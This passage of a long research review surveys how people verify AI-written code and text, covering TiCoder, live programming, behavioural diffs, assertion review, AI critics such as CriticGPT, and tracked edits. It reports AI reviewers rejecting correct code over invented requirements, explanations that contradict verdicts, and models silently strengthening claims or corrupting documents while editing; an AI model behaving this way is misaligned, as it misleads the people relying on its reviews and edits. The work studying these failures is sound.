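| Asks people to confirm or reject two tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asks people to supply two outputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Confirming or rejecting tests significantly improved correctness, but supplying outputs did not. Both designs significantly reduced the reported workload. The differences in time were not significant, so answering the questions did not slow people down much.

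Part of the gain comes from having fewer programs to choose between. Going from five candidates to three raises the chance of a correct random guess from 20% to about 33%, which is too small a change to explain a rise from 40% to 84%, though the percentages are rough with 15 participants. The tests also gave people something concrete to reason about. Participants without tests struggled to ask the experimenter about an unclear task until they made up their own example.

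People found it easier to confirm an answer than to produce one. One task was to find the smallest whole number missing from a list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer accepted it. When the assistant left the answer blank, half of the participants typed 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. In another task, everyone rejected both of the proposed outputs, which were wrong, but at least one was easy to spot because it treated "Hello_world" as a string of lowercase words.

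A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct candidate, so anyone who typed 3 could no longer find the right program. The researchers therefore consider it essential to let people skip a question when they are unsure.

They also simulated the process on 427 programming problems, using a correct solution to answer the questions. With a version of GPT-4, the share of problems on which the top-ranked program was right rose from 67% to 82% after one yes-or-no question, and to 84% after five. A real user would sometimes answer wrongly, so these figures are an upper limit. The model's 100 candidates included a correct program for only 87% of the problems, so more questions could not raise the share above that.

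### What a few examples leave out

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, object that tests cover only a sample of what a program does and can miss unusual cases. An example is also hard to judge when nobody can easily tell what the right output should be, as with a statistical analysis or a trading strategy.

Their alternative still has the reviewer read, but in English instead of code. The tool translates the code into structured sentences, mostly using fixed rules, and a language model compares these with the user's request. The interface opens the doubtful sentences and asks the user a question about each. The tool corrects the code based on the answers, and other software then checks details such as whether the program calls its libraries properly.

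The researchers examined about 400 bugs in programs by two 2026 models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. More than 80% were recognisable in the English version. Of those, 44% to 47% arose because the request left something open and the model made a plausible choice. This supports asking the user questions, as both systems do, over having a machine check the code against the request alone.

In the shop's case, the English translation might not help much by itself. It keeps familiar symbols, so the owner could still be reading `order_total > 50`. The owner would benefit only if the language model generated a question about the `>` sign. GPT-5.4 generated about nine questions for an ordinary task and 86 for a task based on a finance paper. About two thirds of the questions on ordinary tasks and 55% of those on finance tasks led to a correction.

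Eight people, half of them with little programming experience, tried the system alongside TiCoder and two other tools. They rated it the most helpful for finding problems and less laborious than TiCoder. But each person used each tool only twice, and success meant that the final program worked after the model had repaired it. A good result could therefore reflect better repairs as well as better judgement by the users.

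### Showing values while the code runs

Live programming also shows the reviewer what the code does. The editor reruns the program after every edit and displays the current values beside each line. With an order of 50 euros, the shop's owner would see that the comparison was false and the fee was still 4.90. A test result shows only that the answer is wrong, while these values also show where it went wrong.

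In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people, 15 of them students, to check AI suggestions for two Python tasks. Eight saw live values. The other nine could run the code with a button but had to add print statements to see any values. Each task had five suggestions and a ten-minute limit.

One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string and, in a tie, to return the pair that came first in the alphabet. None of the five suggestions was correct, and some were wrong only in how they handled ties. Three of the nine people without live values submitted a solution with this error and believed it was right. One of them had not run it. The other two had run one suggestion on the string provided and had not noticed that the string contained a tie. One also relied on a comment that wrongly said the code used alphabetical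 order.

Nobody with live values made this mistake. Five of the eight found the problem in the intermediate values, where two pairs had the same count. The problem wasn't visible in the final output, which was a plausible pair of letters.

The other task was to calculate statistics from a table of data about dogs, and two of the five suggestions were correct. Three people without live values ran out of time before they finished checking, while nobody with live values did. Ferdowsi and colleagues count this as underreliance on the AI, though being slow to check code is not quite the same as distrusting it. People with live values also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration on this task, but not on the task with letter pairs.

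All six failures were in the group without live values, but the difference was not statistically significant on either task (p = 0.21 for each). The researchers conclude that live programming leads to more accurate judgements. Three failures against none on each task is promising, but in groups this small it could easily be chance.

The letter task also depended on the researchers supplying a string with a tie in it, which the live values then made visible. If the shop's owner watched the program handle an order of 60 euros, every value on the screen would look right. Live programming would work better with something like TiCoder's search for a revealing case.

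### Comparing the behaviour of two versions

When a change modifies an existing program, the old version can supply the comparison. A behavioural diff runs both versions on the same inputs and shows where the results differ. Take the later change to the shop, in which the agent limited free delivery to Germany and altered `>=` to `>` by mistake:

| Order | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
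| 60 euros, to Germany | free | free |
| 60 euros, to France | free | 4.90 |
| 50 euros, to Germany | free | 4.90 |

The owner asked for the change to the French order. The change to the German order of 50 euros is the error, and here the owner can see that it makes a customer pay more. A structural diff would mark the altered sign, but the owner would still have to work out whom it affects.

A behavioural diff would have helped less with the shop's original change. Both versions charge 4.90 for an order of 50 euros, so a display that listed only the differences would omit the one order that the agent got wrong.

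The hard part is finding inputs that reach the changed code. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) gives a language model the diff and a list of the project's public functions that lead to the changed lines. The model writes tests, and the system runs each one on the old and new versions of the code. If the tests miss some of the changed lines, the system prompts the model with those lines to write more tests. It reports a difference when the outputs don't match, when only one version fails, or when the two fail with different kinds of error. It discards tests whose results vary from one run to the next.

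DiffTestGen exposed a difference in behavior in 78.2% of 463 pull requests from four Python projects. On the larger of its two datasets, it took about 16 minutes and cost about four US cents per pull request. When it found a difference in a pull request from that dataset, an average of about 12 tests exposed one. These tests often exposed the same difference, so an interface would have to group them.

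Most of the differences are also intended, since programmers usually change code to change what it does. For 70 pull requests in which only their system had found a difference, Hu and colleagues had a language model compare a sample of the differences with each pull request's description. The model flagged seven pull requests as accidental breakage, and the researchers confirmed five. A reviewer would have to find such cases in a much longer list of intended changes.

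*SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) addresses code changes that are meant to preserve behaviour. In its opening example, a programmer replaces a few lines that copy a list with a single line that returns a view of the original. The edit looks like tidying, but any program that later tries to add an item to the list will crash. SemaDiff uses a language model to write a small piece of code that calls the changed functions, along with tests for it, and runs the tests on the old and new versions.

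The researchers tested SemaDiff on 183 changes to Java projects that they had labelled by hand. They had to debate 41 of the labels and sometimes wrote tests to settle them. SemaDiff detected 53 of the 95 changes that altered behaviour and raised no false alarms on the other 88. A reviewer could trust any difference it reported, but a report of no difference would be weak evidence that behaviour was unchanged. An interface that labelled every change without a reported difference "behaviour unchanged" would have been wrong 42 times, or slightly less often if it left out the few changes on which the system failed to run.

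Reading the code was more accurate overall than running it, at least for a machine. GPT-5 judged 86% of the changes correctly from the diff alone, though more than 15% of its alarms were false, while SemaDiff judged 76% correctly. But running the code provides an example with each alarm that a person can inspect. Neither team tested its system with human reviewers, so it isn't known how well people would judge those examples.

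### When people have to approve a general rule

Examples are easy to understand, but each covers only one case, while an assertion covers every case. An assertion for the shop could be that the delivery fee must be zero whenever the order total is at least 50 euros. It is usually shorter than the program, and a computer can check it each time the program runs. Some researchers have therefore proposed that people review assertions or other specifications and leave the code to machines.

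The best evidence against this proposal is Kaufman and Murali's experiment, in which 86 programmers were right about 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones. Each participant judged up to ten assertions a language model had written about short Python functions. They saw the function, a description of what it should do and, in most cases, a comment explaining the assertion. The researchers told them to assume the function was correct, which made the task easier than a real review, where the code may be wrong too.

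The two accuracy figures give a d′ of about 0.6, so participants were poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones and were also inclined to accept what they saw. More experience with programming, Python or assertions did not predict better judgements. People who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97.

The results were most lopsided for a function that returned the numbers two lists had in common, without repeats. Of those who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it, but only 10% rejected the incorrect one. The incorrect assertion looked reasonable but failed whenever the first list contained a shared number twice. This fault is hard to see in the logic but obvious in an example. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns a single 1, while the assertion requires two.

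Participants were sometimes too skeptical rather than too trusting. For a bracket-matching function, 82% rejected the incorrect assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. Accuracy evidently depended heavily on how the assertion was written.

Plain-English explanations brought no overall benefit, even when they described the assertion exactly. People were less accurate with comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with exact comments. Their accuracy with the incomplete comments was about 54%, compared with 63% with no comment, though that difference could be chance. They were also significantly more confident with the incomplete comments than with none (4.25 compared with 3.99 on a five-point scale). A reviewer who reads "orders over the threshold ship free" above an assertion may likewise feel they understand the rule without having checked the boundary.

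Ten more developers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They did best when they could check each part of an assertion against the description. In 18 of the 29 cases where they thought an assertion was wrong, they worked through an example that would make it fail. But in 14 of those 18, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. People can evidently use a counterexample, but they seldom look for one before they suspect a problem.

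These results do not contradict TiCoder's. TiCoder's participants judged single cases, such as whether a particular list should give 0, while Kaufman and Murali's participants judged logical statements about every possible case. Reading such a statement is much like reading code. The assertion for the shop also contains a comparison sign, and a reviewer who overlooks the `>` in the program may overlook the sign in the assertion too.

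### Reviewing formal specifications

A formal specification describes correct behaviour precisely enough for a computer to prove that a program meets it. AI has made such proofs much easier to produce, so more of the risk now lies in whether the specification describes what somebody wanted. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used language models to write specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, for more than 3,000 programming problems. Each specification gives the rule for a correct output in a general logical form and in a form that a computer can run on test cases, with a proof that the two agree.

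Attempting these proofs exposed mistakes in 31 problems that had already passed the tests and a check by AI judges. But when experts compared 300 of the problems with their original descriptions, they found errors in 21. In nine cases, both versions of the rule contained the same misunderstanding, which a proof that they agree cannot reveal. In the shop example, both versions might mistakenly grant free delivery above 50 euros, and the proof would still succeed.

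Careful expert review found errors that tests, AI judges and proofs had missed. A later attempt to prove the programs correct found one more that the experts had missed. Nobody had planted errors in the programs, so the share of errors the experts caught is unknown.

Ratings of specifications are a poor substitute for that figure. In *SpecSyn* (2026), programmers who had studied a verification tool rated how well specifications captured what a program was meant to do, and they scored the system's specifications about as highly as the reference ones. But people can be as confident about an incorrect assertion as about a correct one, so high scores don't show that the programmers would have noticed a mistake.

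### What to ask people to approve

Since a specification may contain the same wrong comparison sign as the program, an interface could run the proposed rule and show the results for values near the boundary. For example, it could show that orders of 49.99 and 50.00 euros are charged for delivery, while an order of 50.01 euros ships free. The specifications in AuXSpec can be run, so they would support such a display. But none of these experiments had people judge the same error both as a rule and as an example, so we can only guess how much this would help.

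How the question is asked also matters, because an owner asked to confirm that a 50-euro order should be charged 4.90 may agree with a plausible mistake. Asking what the charge should be makes the owner state a view first, as cognitive forcing does. TiCoder's participants did better when they only had to confirm, but the difference between the two designs was not significant, and the participants were working from someone else's description of the task. The owner knows the shop's rule and is therefore less likely to get the answer wrong.

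The owner's approval also covers only the examples the owner has seen. If the owner confirms the right fee for orders of 50 and 60 euros, the handling of vouchers is still unchecked, and the interface should not report that the whole change behaves as intended. It can save the confirmed cases as tests, as TiCoder does. A saved test for an order of 50 euros to a German address would have failed as soon as the agent changed the sign.

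## The case for giving part or all of the review to an AI reviewer

An example helps the shop owner only if somebody picks the right one and the owner notices that the answer is wrong. An AI reviewer could do both jobs. It reads the diff, searches the rest of the program, sometimes runs a test, and lists possible errors. The cautious proposal is for the AI reviewer to comment and a person to decide. A bolder one is for people to stop reading most changes and rely on AI reviewers, automatic tests and monitoring of the released program.

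The argument for the cautious version comes from safety engineering, which combines several imperfect checks so that one may catch what another misses. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, applies this to laboratory safety. People overlook hazards when they are tired, absorbed in a task or used to a risk, whereas a model has different weaknesses. Radpour therefore thinks a model shouldn't be called unsafe because it finds only 70% of hazards, since it may find some that a competent person missed. A needless warning wastes a little time, but a missed hazard can cause an explosion.

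### How the findings reach a person

Some AI reviewers attach each comment to particular lines of the diff, while others write one comment per file or a single message about the whole pull request. Line comments can lead to both errors of automation bias, because people may follow a wrong comment or assume that a line without one is fine.

An owner who relies on a summary can make a different mistake. The summary might say that orders of 50 euros or more now ship free, which is what the owner asked for but not what the code does. The owner would see that the summary matches the request and could miss the error. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how such an error could spread. In its example, an agent links a small visual change to an unrelated bug report, and the change's author approves the link because it looks authoritative. Other agents then summarise the change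 as if it concerned that bug and pick reviewers with the wrong expertise.

Many tools also rank their findings by severity, so a busy reviewer can read the first few and stop. But the AI has to guess how much each error matters, and it may rank the delivery rule below a crash that would never happen in practice.

Programmers did not act on most comments from early AI review tools. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, examined 5,652 review comments on GitHub and used language models to judge whether programmers had later changed the code as suggested. Programmers had made the suggested change for 60% of comments by people. The figures were 19.2% and 6.5% for the two tools that commented on particular lines, and 4.2% and 0.9% for the two that commented on whole files. Short comments that included code were more likely to lead to a change, as were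 reviews that somebody had requested manually.

Programmers are right to ignore a comment that is wrong or empty, and about 40% of the comments from the most popular tool contained no specific suggestion. The tools also ran on models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period. Still, a programmer who has learned to skip such comments will probably skip useful ones too.

### Developers who started from an AI review

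The best experiment on how AI comments affect a reviewer's own search for issues comes from Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs. About 70% made the code harder to maintain, and the rest were functional faults. Twenty-nine developers, with a median of ten years' programming experience, wrote 72 reviews. They started a third of the reviews from scratch, a third from a GPT-4 review, and a third from a review that named every planted issue and that the researchers falsely presented as AI-generated.

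| Starting point | Planted issues found | All issues reported, average | Average time | Confidence, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI review | 50% (median) | 7.7 | 42 minutes | 3.5 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% (median) | 11.8 | 56 minutes | 3.7 |
| Complete review | usually 100% | 9.6 | 57 minutes | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews named 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers who started from those reviews added few of the remaining ones. These developers reported more issues in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of the planted issues at 2.2 on a three-point scale and that of GPT-4's additional issues at 1.6. In one program, GPT-4 missed a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

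The AI reviews also changed where people looked. Developers given GPT-4's review mostly stayed near the places it had flagged, and commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for developers without one. The single existing comment in Spadini and others' experiment had no such effect, but GPT-4's reviews listed almost nine issues on average, and a list that long is easier to mistake for a finished review.

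Neither the times nor the confidence ratings differed significantly, though Tufano and colleagues warn that with 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could have missed real differences. Even the complete review saved no time, because people had to read each comment and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished, but they did not test this.

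### OpenAI's critic model

An AI critic did improve people's reviews in an experiment at OpenAI that same year. The company paid contractors to judge ChatGPT's answers and used their ratings to train it, so training could reward errors the contractors missed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out such errors. Contractors hid subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned to write the kind they rated highly.

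In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, although the contractors typically spent 50 minutes on each critique. Another test used code in which a contractor had previously found a real error, and compared people alone, the critic alone and people who started from the critic's comments. People with the critic wrote more complete critiques than people alone, and did better than them 60% of the time. Their critiques were no more complete than the critic's own, but included fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. People alone reported the fewest of these.

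The contractors in these teams mainly filtered the critic's comments, often deleting them and less often adding their own. Tufano and colleagues' developers also stayed close to the list they were given, but their list came from an ordinary GPT-4 prompt that found slightly fewer planted issues than people did. Starting from an AI review seems to help when the AI finds more issues than the person would have, and the person mostly removes the AI's mistakes.

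McAleese and colleagues also found that critiques with more claims identified more real bugs but also more invented ones. By adjusting the length of critiques, they could either catch more bugs or report fewer false ones, much as a human reviewer can change the threshold for rejecting code. The code samples were short, and all these models are now old.

### How many bugs current agents find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much harder test. It used 1,000 pull requests from 98 public projects, and each pull request contained a bug that people had later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were found after the change had passed review. The agent received each pull request's diff, title and description, and a copy of the whole project, but nobody told it that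 there was a bug.

The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, listed the known bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases. Each review took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars. Opus 4.6, a model from the same family released months earlier, reached 47.7%. The Opus 5 agent ranked its findings fairly well. Its first finding was the known bug in about 42% of cases, and reading ten findings instead of five raised the total only to about 77%.

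Other things being equal, agents did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed program code with tests or settings. Their odds of success were about half as high on pull requests that fixed an earlier bug, perhaps because they checked whether the fix worked and overlooked what else it broke. They were also less likely to find minor bugs and usability problems. Their odds of success were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the diff. That partly explains why performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from two large private projects, where fewer than a quarter of the bugs were visible in the diff.

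Across the leading models, the agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their effort reading and searching, and only about 8% running code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. An agent could make the same mistake in the shop's code if a comment above `> 50` read "free delivery from 50 euros".

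Every change in the benchmark contained a known bug, so the results give a hit rate but no false alarm rate. Raising five plausible complaints about every correct change would not have lowered an agent's score.

### Rejecting correct code for the wrong reasons

False alarms were the main problem in a March 2026 experiment by Jin and Chen, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*. They gave five models a correct and a faulty solution to each of more than 700 programming tasks. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether it met the task's description. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73.2% when it also had to explain a rejection and propose a correction.

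The longer prompt made some models stricter without making them better at telling faulty solutions from correct ones. On another set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 93.4% of faulty solutions and 58.5% of correct ones with the short prompt, and 94.6% and 62.3% with the long one. Its d′, a measure of how well it separated the two, was about 1.3 both times. Some of the rejections of correct solutions may be defensible, because a short description can allow more than one correct program.

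In nearly half of the wrongful rejections, the model reported a logic error, often without an example that would show it. In 14%, it cited a requirement that didn't exist. In another 13%, it flagged a correct boundary, such as by recommending `<=` where `<` was right. A shop owner might therefore get a confident comment saying to change a sign that was already right.

The explanations were unreliable even when the verdict was right. Models that correctly rejected faulty code nearly always described the symptom, such as a wrong result, but named the right kind of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and tasks. Some explanations also contradicted the verdict. In most of these cases, GPT-4o rejected the code but gave an explanation that read like an approval, while Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to approve the code and then describe a fault in it. Either kind of contradiction could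 mislead a person who relies on the explanation to decide whether to trust the verdict.

Jin and Chen reduced the false alarms by running the model's proposed correction alongside the original code. They overturned the rejection if both versions passed the tests and behaved identically. On the first set of tasks, wrongful rejections fell from an average of 54.8% across the models to 16.3%, though the models accepted slightly more faulty code. But the check relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, and a team with tests that good would need the model's opinion less. The models were also older than those in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, and they could not search a project or run anything.

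### When a second reader helps

Suppose a person misses 20 of 100 faulty changes and an AI reviewer misses 30 of the same 100. How many get past both depends on how the AI does with the 20 that the person missed:

missed by both = missed by the person × share of those that the AI also misses

| Relation between their misses | The AI also misses | At least one catches, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 6 of the 20 | 94 |
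| Partly shared | 12 of the 20 | 88 |
| The AI misses everything the person misses | 20 of the 20 | 80 |

The AI catches 70 changes in every row, but in the last row it catches none that the human missed. Radpour gets the first row's 94 from the same two rates by assuming that the AI's misses are unrelated to the human's.

Yang and colleagues' results can be used to test the assumption that human and AI reviewers' misses are unrelated. Their best agent missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those they had missed, or 28.1% overall. The bugs were chosen so that human reviewers had missed half of them, so if the misses were unrelated, about 14% of the bugs would have got past both. In fact 17.9% did, so person and agent together caught 82.1% instead of 86%. The agent did somewhat worse on the bugs that people had missed, but it still found nearly two thirds of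 them.

That total comes from adding the agent's findings to old human reviews. The reviewers had not seen the agent's comments, so the comments could not distract them. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers found about 50% of the issues alone and GPT-4 found 42%. If they had searched separately and missed issues independently of each other, together they would have found about 71%. Developers who read GPT-4's review before doing their own found 50%. The comparison is rough because it mixes a median with an average, but it supports asking for the person's findings before showing the AI's.

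False alarms also add up. If the person wrongly objects to 5% of correct changes and the AI to 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will object to about 14%. Somebody then has to sort the valid objections from the false alarms.

When an AI wrote the code, an AI reviewer may miss its mistakes, because models often make the same ones. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Asking the same model twice can still be useful, since the findings of two passes overlapped by only 52.2%. But a second pass that edits the code can introduce errors. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes one that replaced a correct rule with a faulty one. It also reports that review helped more when the first model had checked its own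 work less.

Using models from different companies may help less than people expect. Yang and colleagues merged three reviews into one list, using either the same model three times or three different models. Both lists did slightly better than a single review, but the mixed models did no better than the repeated one. Telling the single model to be more comprehensive helped more than mixing models did, and cost about the same as one ordinary review.

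Combining AI reviewers doesn't help when a requirement is missing from both their training and their prompts. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short functions and had AI models review them without a statement of the rules. Claude caught all five textbook boundary errors every time. But when a function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, all five of Claude's reviews described the swapped figures as the official ones. A Google model caught that error each time. All four models missed a violation of a hospital coding rule that bars certain codes from being the main diagnosis. Tests written from the rules caught everything, although Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were. These experiments are tiny and were built to make a point, but the same limit applies to the shop. Given only the code, an AI reviewer has no basis for flagging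 `> 50`. Given the owner's words as well, it has a good chance of catching the wrong sign, but it still can't settle the voucher question.

### Ending line-by-line human review

The software developer William Martin accepts much of this but goes further. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) describes working under the rule "I will not read a line of this code". Fixed checks block the faults that AI code tends to have, such as duplication and meaningless tests. Several models then review the change, one seeing only the diff, another the whole project and a third only the specification. Agents fix the problems these reviewers find and repeat the cycle. Martin writes the requirements and tries out the finished program as a user would.

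Martin's argument for AI review is about cost. Another AI pass is cheap, and a bug matters less when an agent can repair it quickly. Human review also missed bugs, and much of it concerned style. Martin admits that it isn't safe to stop reading code and that some bugs will reach users. Programmers also used to learn the code and each other's methods through review, so a team without human review would need another way to learn them.

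The evidence is one developer's experience. The argument works best for bugs that somebody will notice. Monitoring catches a crash or a slow reply, but it would not catch the shop's wrong delivery charge, because the program runs normally and the customer may not know the rule. The owner could find the error while trying out the shop, but only with an order of exactly 50 euros. The agent's own tests may repeat the error, and Martin doesn't read them.

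Yang and colleagues conclude that agents are ready to work without people only on narrow changes with minor consequences. For anything more serious, they want an accountable person to make the final decision. They also want people to pay more attention to large or mixed changes and to long-term maintenance, where people still did better than agents. They advise teams to split up unrelated changes, give the agent written information about the project, and keep measuring its performance on their own past bugs.

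The shop's change would probably qualify as narrow and minor. It adds two lines, and an agent with the owner's request has everything it needs to find the mistake. If the agent misses it, the shop can refund a few delivery charges. The same wrong sign in a rule for which payments need a second signature would look just as small in the diff, so a team can't use the size of a change to decide whether a person should read it.

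## The case for showing sources and tracked changes beside generated text

A reviewer can check a shop's delivery rule by running the program with an order of 50 euros, but there is no such test for a letter, a contract or a medical summary. The reviewer typically sees only the finished text, without the earlier draft or the source documents. Some researchers and tool designers think people approve errors in such text because the interface doesn't show them what they need to find the errors. They think it should mark every word the AI changed and put the evidence next to each claim.

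Different near misses need different displays:

| Near miss | What the reviewer needs to see |
|---|---|
| An edit for style changes a fact | The earlier draft, with every altered word marked |
| The cited source doesn't support the claim | The relevant passage of the source, next to the claim |
| The text leaves out something important | The points in the source that the text doesn't mention |

### One sentence edited for tone

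Suppose the shop's owner tries free delivery for two weeks and then writes to a lender about the results. The owner asks an AI system to make the letter sound more professional. One sentence changes as follows, with deleted words struck through and added words in bold:

> Early results ~~look good~~ **are encouraging**, and free delivery ~~may reduce~~ **reduces** the number of ~~baskets that people give up on~~ **abandoned baskets**.

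Two of the changes affect only style, but the middle one turns a possibility into a fact. In a clean copy, "reduces" would look normal. With the changes marked, the owner can see that "may" is gone. But the display marks all three changes the same way, so in a ten-page document the owner could easily accept this one along with dozens of harmless ones.

The lender has never seen the draft, so they would need the evidence instead. If the trial's figures appeared beside the sentence and showed a fall from 300 abandoned baskets to 290, the lender could see that "reduces" was too strong. Neither display would necessarily reveal that the shop also held a sale during those two weeks. Tracked changes would show the omission if the draft mentioned the sale and the AI cut it, but not if the AI wrote the letter from the shop's records and never mentioned the sale.

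### How often models change the meaning

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models change the certainty of scientific findings when they reword them. Five models paraphrased 397 sentences about findings, and another model compared each paraphrase with the original without knowing which was which. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty. When the researchers asked for a newspaper style instead, the range was 44% to 75%. Across both tasks, three of the five models made findings sound more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them sound less certain. The other two did both about equally often.

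These figures include slight changes, and people often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. In a check with 129 people, the judging model's judgments matched the group's average opinion more closely than a typical participant's did.

Larger models were not consistently better at preserving certainty. When writing in newspaper style, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of findings, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. When told to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the certainty, the models still changed the certainty of 40% of paraphrased findings on average, down from 51%. They then weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them, so the overall bias nearly disappeared.

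Repeated editing can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A display that compares each version only with the previous one would show that change in small steps, so the reviewer needs to see everything that has changed since a person last approved the text.

A model asked to correct only the grammar can still change an argument. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps" America was not ready. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, removed "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the comparison.

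The models' revisions generally changed the essays' meaning more than the students' own revisions did, even when the researchers asked the models for minimal edits. The researchers estimated meaning with software that represents each essay as a point in space, so the result doesn't show how many statements became wrong. The models may have made larger changes because they had an expert's feedback on each essay, though the students had revised with the same feedback.

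Published writing has changed in the same direction. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. AI editing could explain the fall, but researchers may also have changed how they write.

### Silent changes in longer documents

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music. They gave each model an editing task followed by its reverse, such as splitting a ledger into files by type of expense and then merging them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing a correct answer for every edit.

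After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the documents' content, up from 3% to 6% after the first pair. These percentages come from a score that gives more weight to important details, so they aren't counts of wrong words. Python programs were the only kind of document that most models returned practically intact.

Most of the damage came from occasional serious failures, each of which lowered the score by at least 10 points in a single pair of edits. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. Those errors are harder to notice, because a recipe with 800 grams of butter instead of 200 still looks complete. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test, and many everyday edits are simpler than splitting and merging a ledger.

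When the researchers gave four of the models basic tools for editing files and running code, all four did worse, by an average of six points. The models still often wrote out whole files instead of editing only the relevant part, which might have caused fewer accidental changes. An interface should therefore compare the original and edited files directly, as a code diff does, and not rely on the model's description of its changes.

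A reordered document, like moved code, needs something closer to a structural diff than a word-by-word comparison. The researchers' scoring software divided each document into parts, such as a recipe's ingredients, quantities and steps, so it could ignore a new order or a conversion from 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms and still detect a wrong amount. A review interface could use the same method to show only the parts that differ.

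### Tracked edits and warnings in InkSync

Chatbots often answer an editing request with a complete new version, which leaves the writer to find the changes. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 64 professionals, 17% of whom said they copied the whole new version into their document. The paper also introduces InkSync, an editor that makes the model propose separate edits instead. For each edit, the model supplies the exact words to replace, the new words and a label stating whether the edit adds information. InkSync marks the edits in the document for the writer to accept or dismiss one by one, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

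If the model labels an edit as adding information, InkSync warns the writer that the information is unverified. The writer can click "Verify" to get suggested web searches. A separate audit view later highlights all the remaining AI-written text for the writer or someone else to check. The researchers checked 200 of the model's labels by hand and agreed with 97.5% of them.

The researchers tested the warnings with 35 people who were customising sales emails for a travel agency, and secretly told the model to include subtle factual errors in about half of its suggestions. With tracked edits but no warnings, people kept 23.4% of the wrong edits out of their emails. With the warnings and suggested searches, they kept out 43.5%. When someone also audited the email afterwards, the editing and the audit together stopped or detected 73%.

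With tracked edits alone, people therefore let through about three quarters of the errors. Seeing that the AI has added a museum doesn't tell the writer whether the museum is open. The warnings and searches helped more, but people apparently did the task without them first, so some of the gain may come from practice or growing suspicion. The paper doesn't report how many correct edits people dismissed, so d′ can't be calculated. The test was also far from normal use, because half of the suggestions were wrong.

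The warning might not have helped with the owner's letter. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" adds no new place, date or number, so the model could reasonably label it a change of style. An editor could add a separate warning for edits that remove words such as "may", alter a number or delete "not". This would direct the owner to the middle change, though it would also flag some harmless edits.

### Whether people follow the links

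When an AI writes a claim from scratch, reviewers have no earlier draft to compare it with, and the usual evidence is a link to a source. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested such links with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The d′ values below are calculated from the pooled acceptance rates.

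| Shown with the AI's answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% | −0.3 |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | −0.2 |
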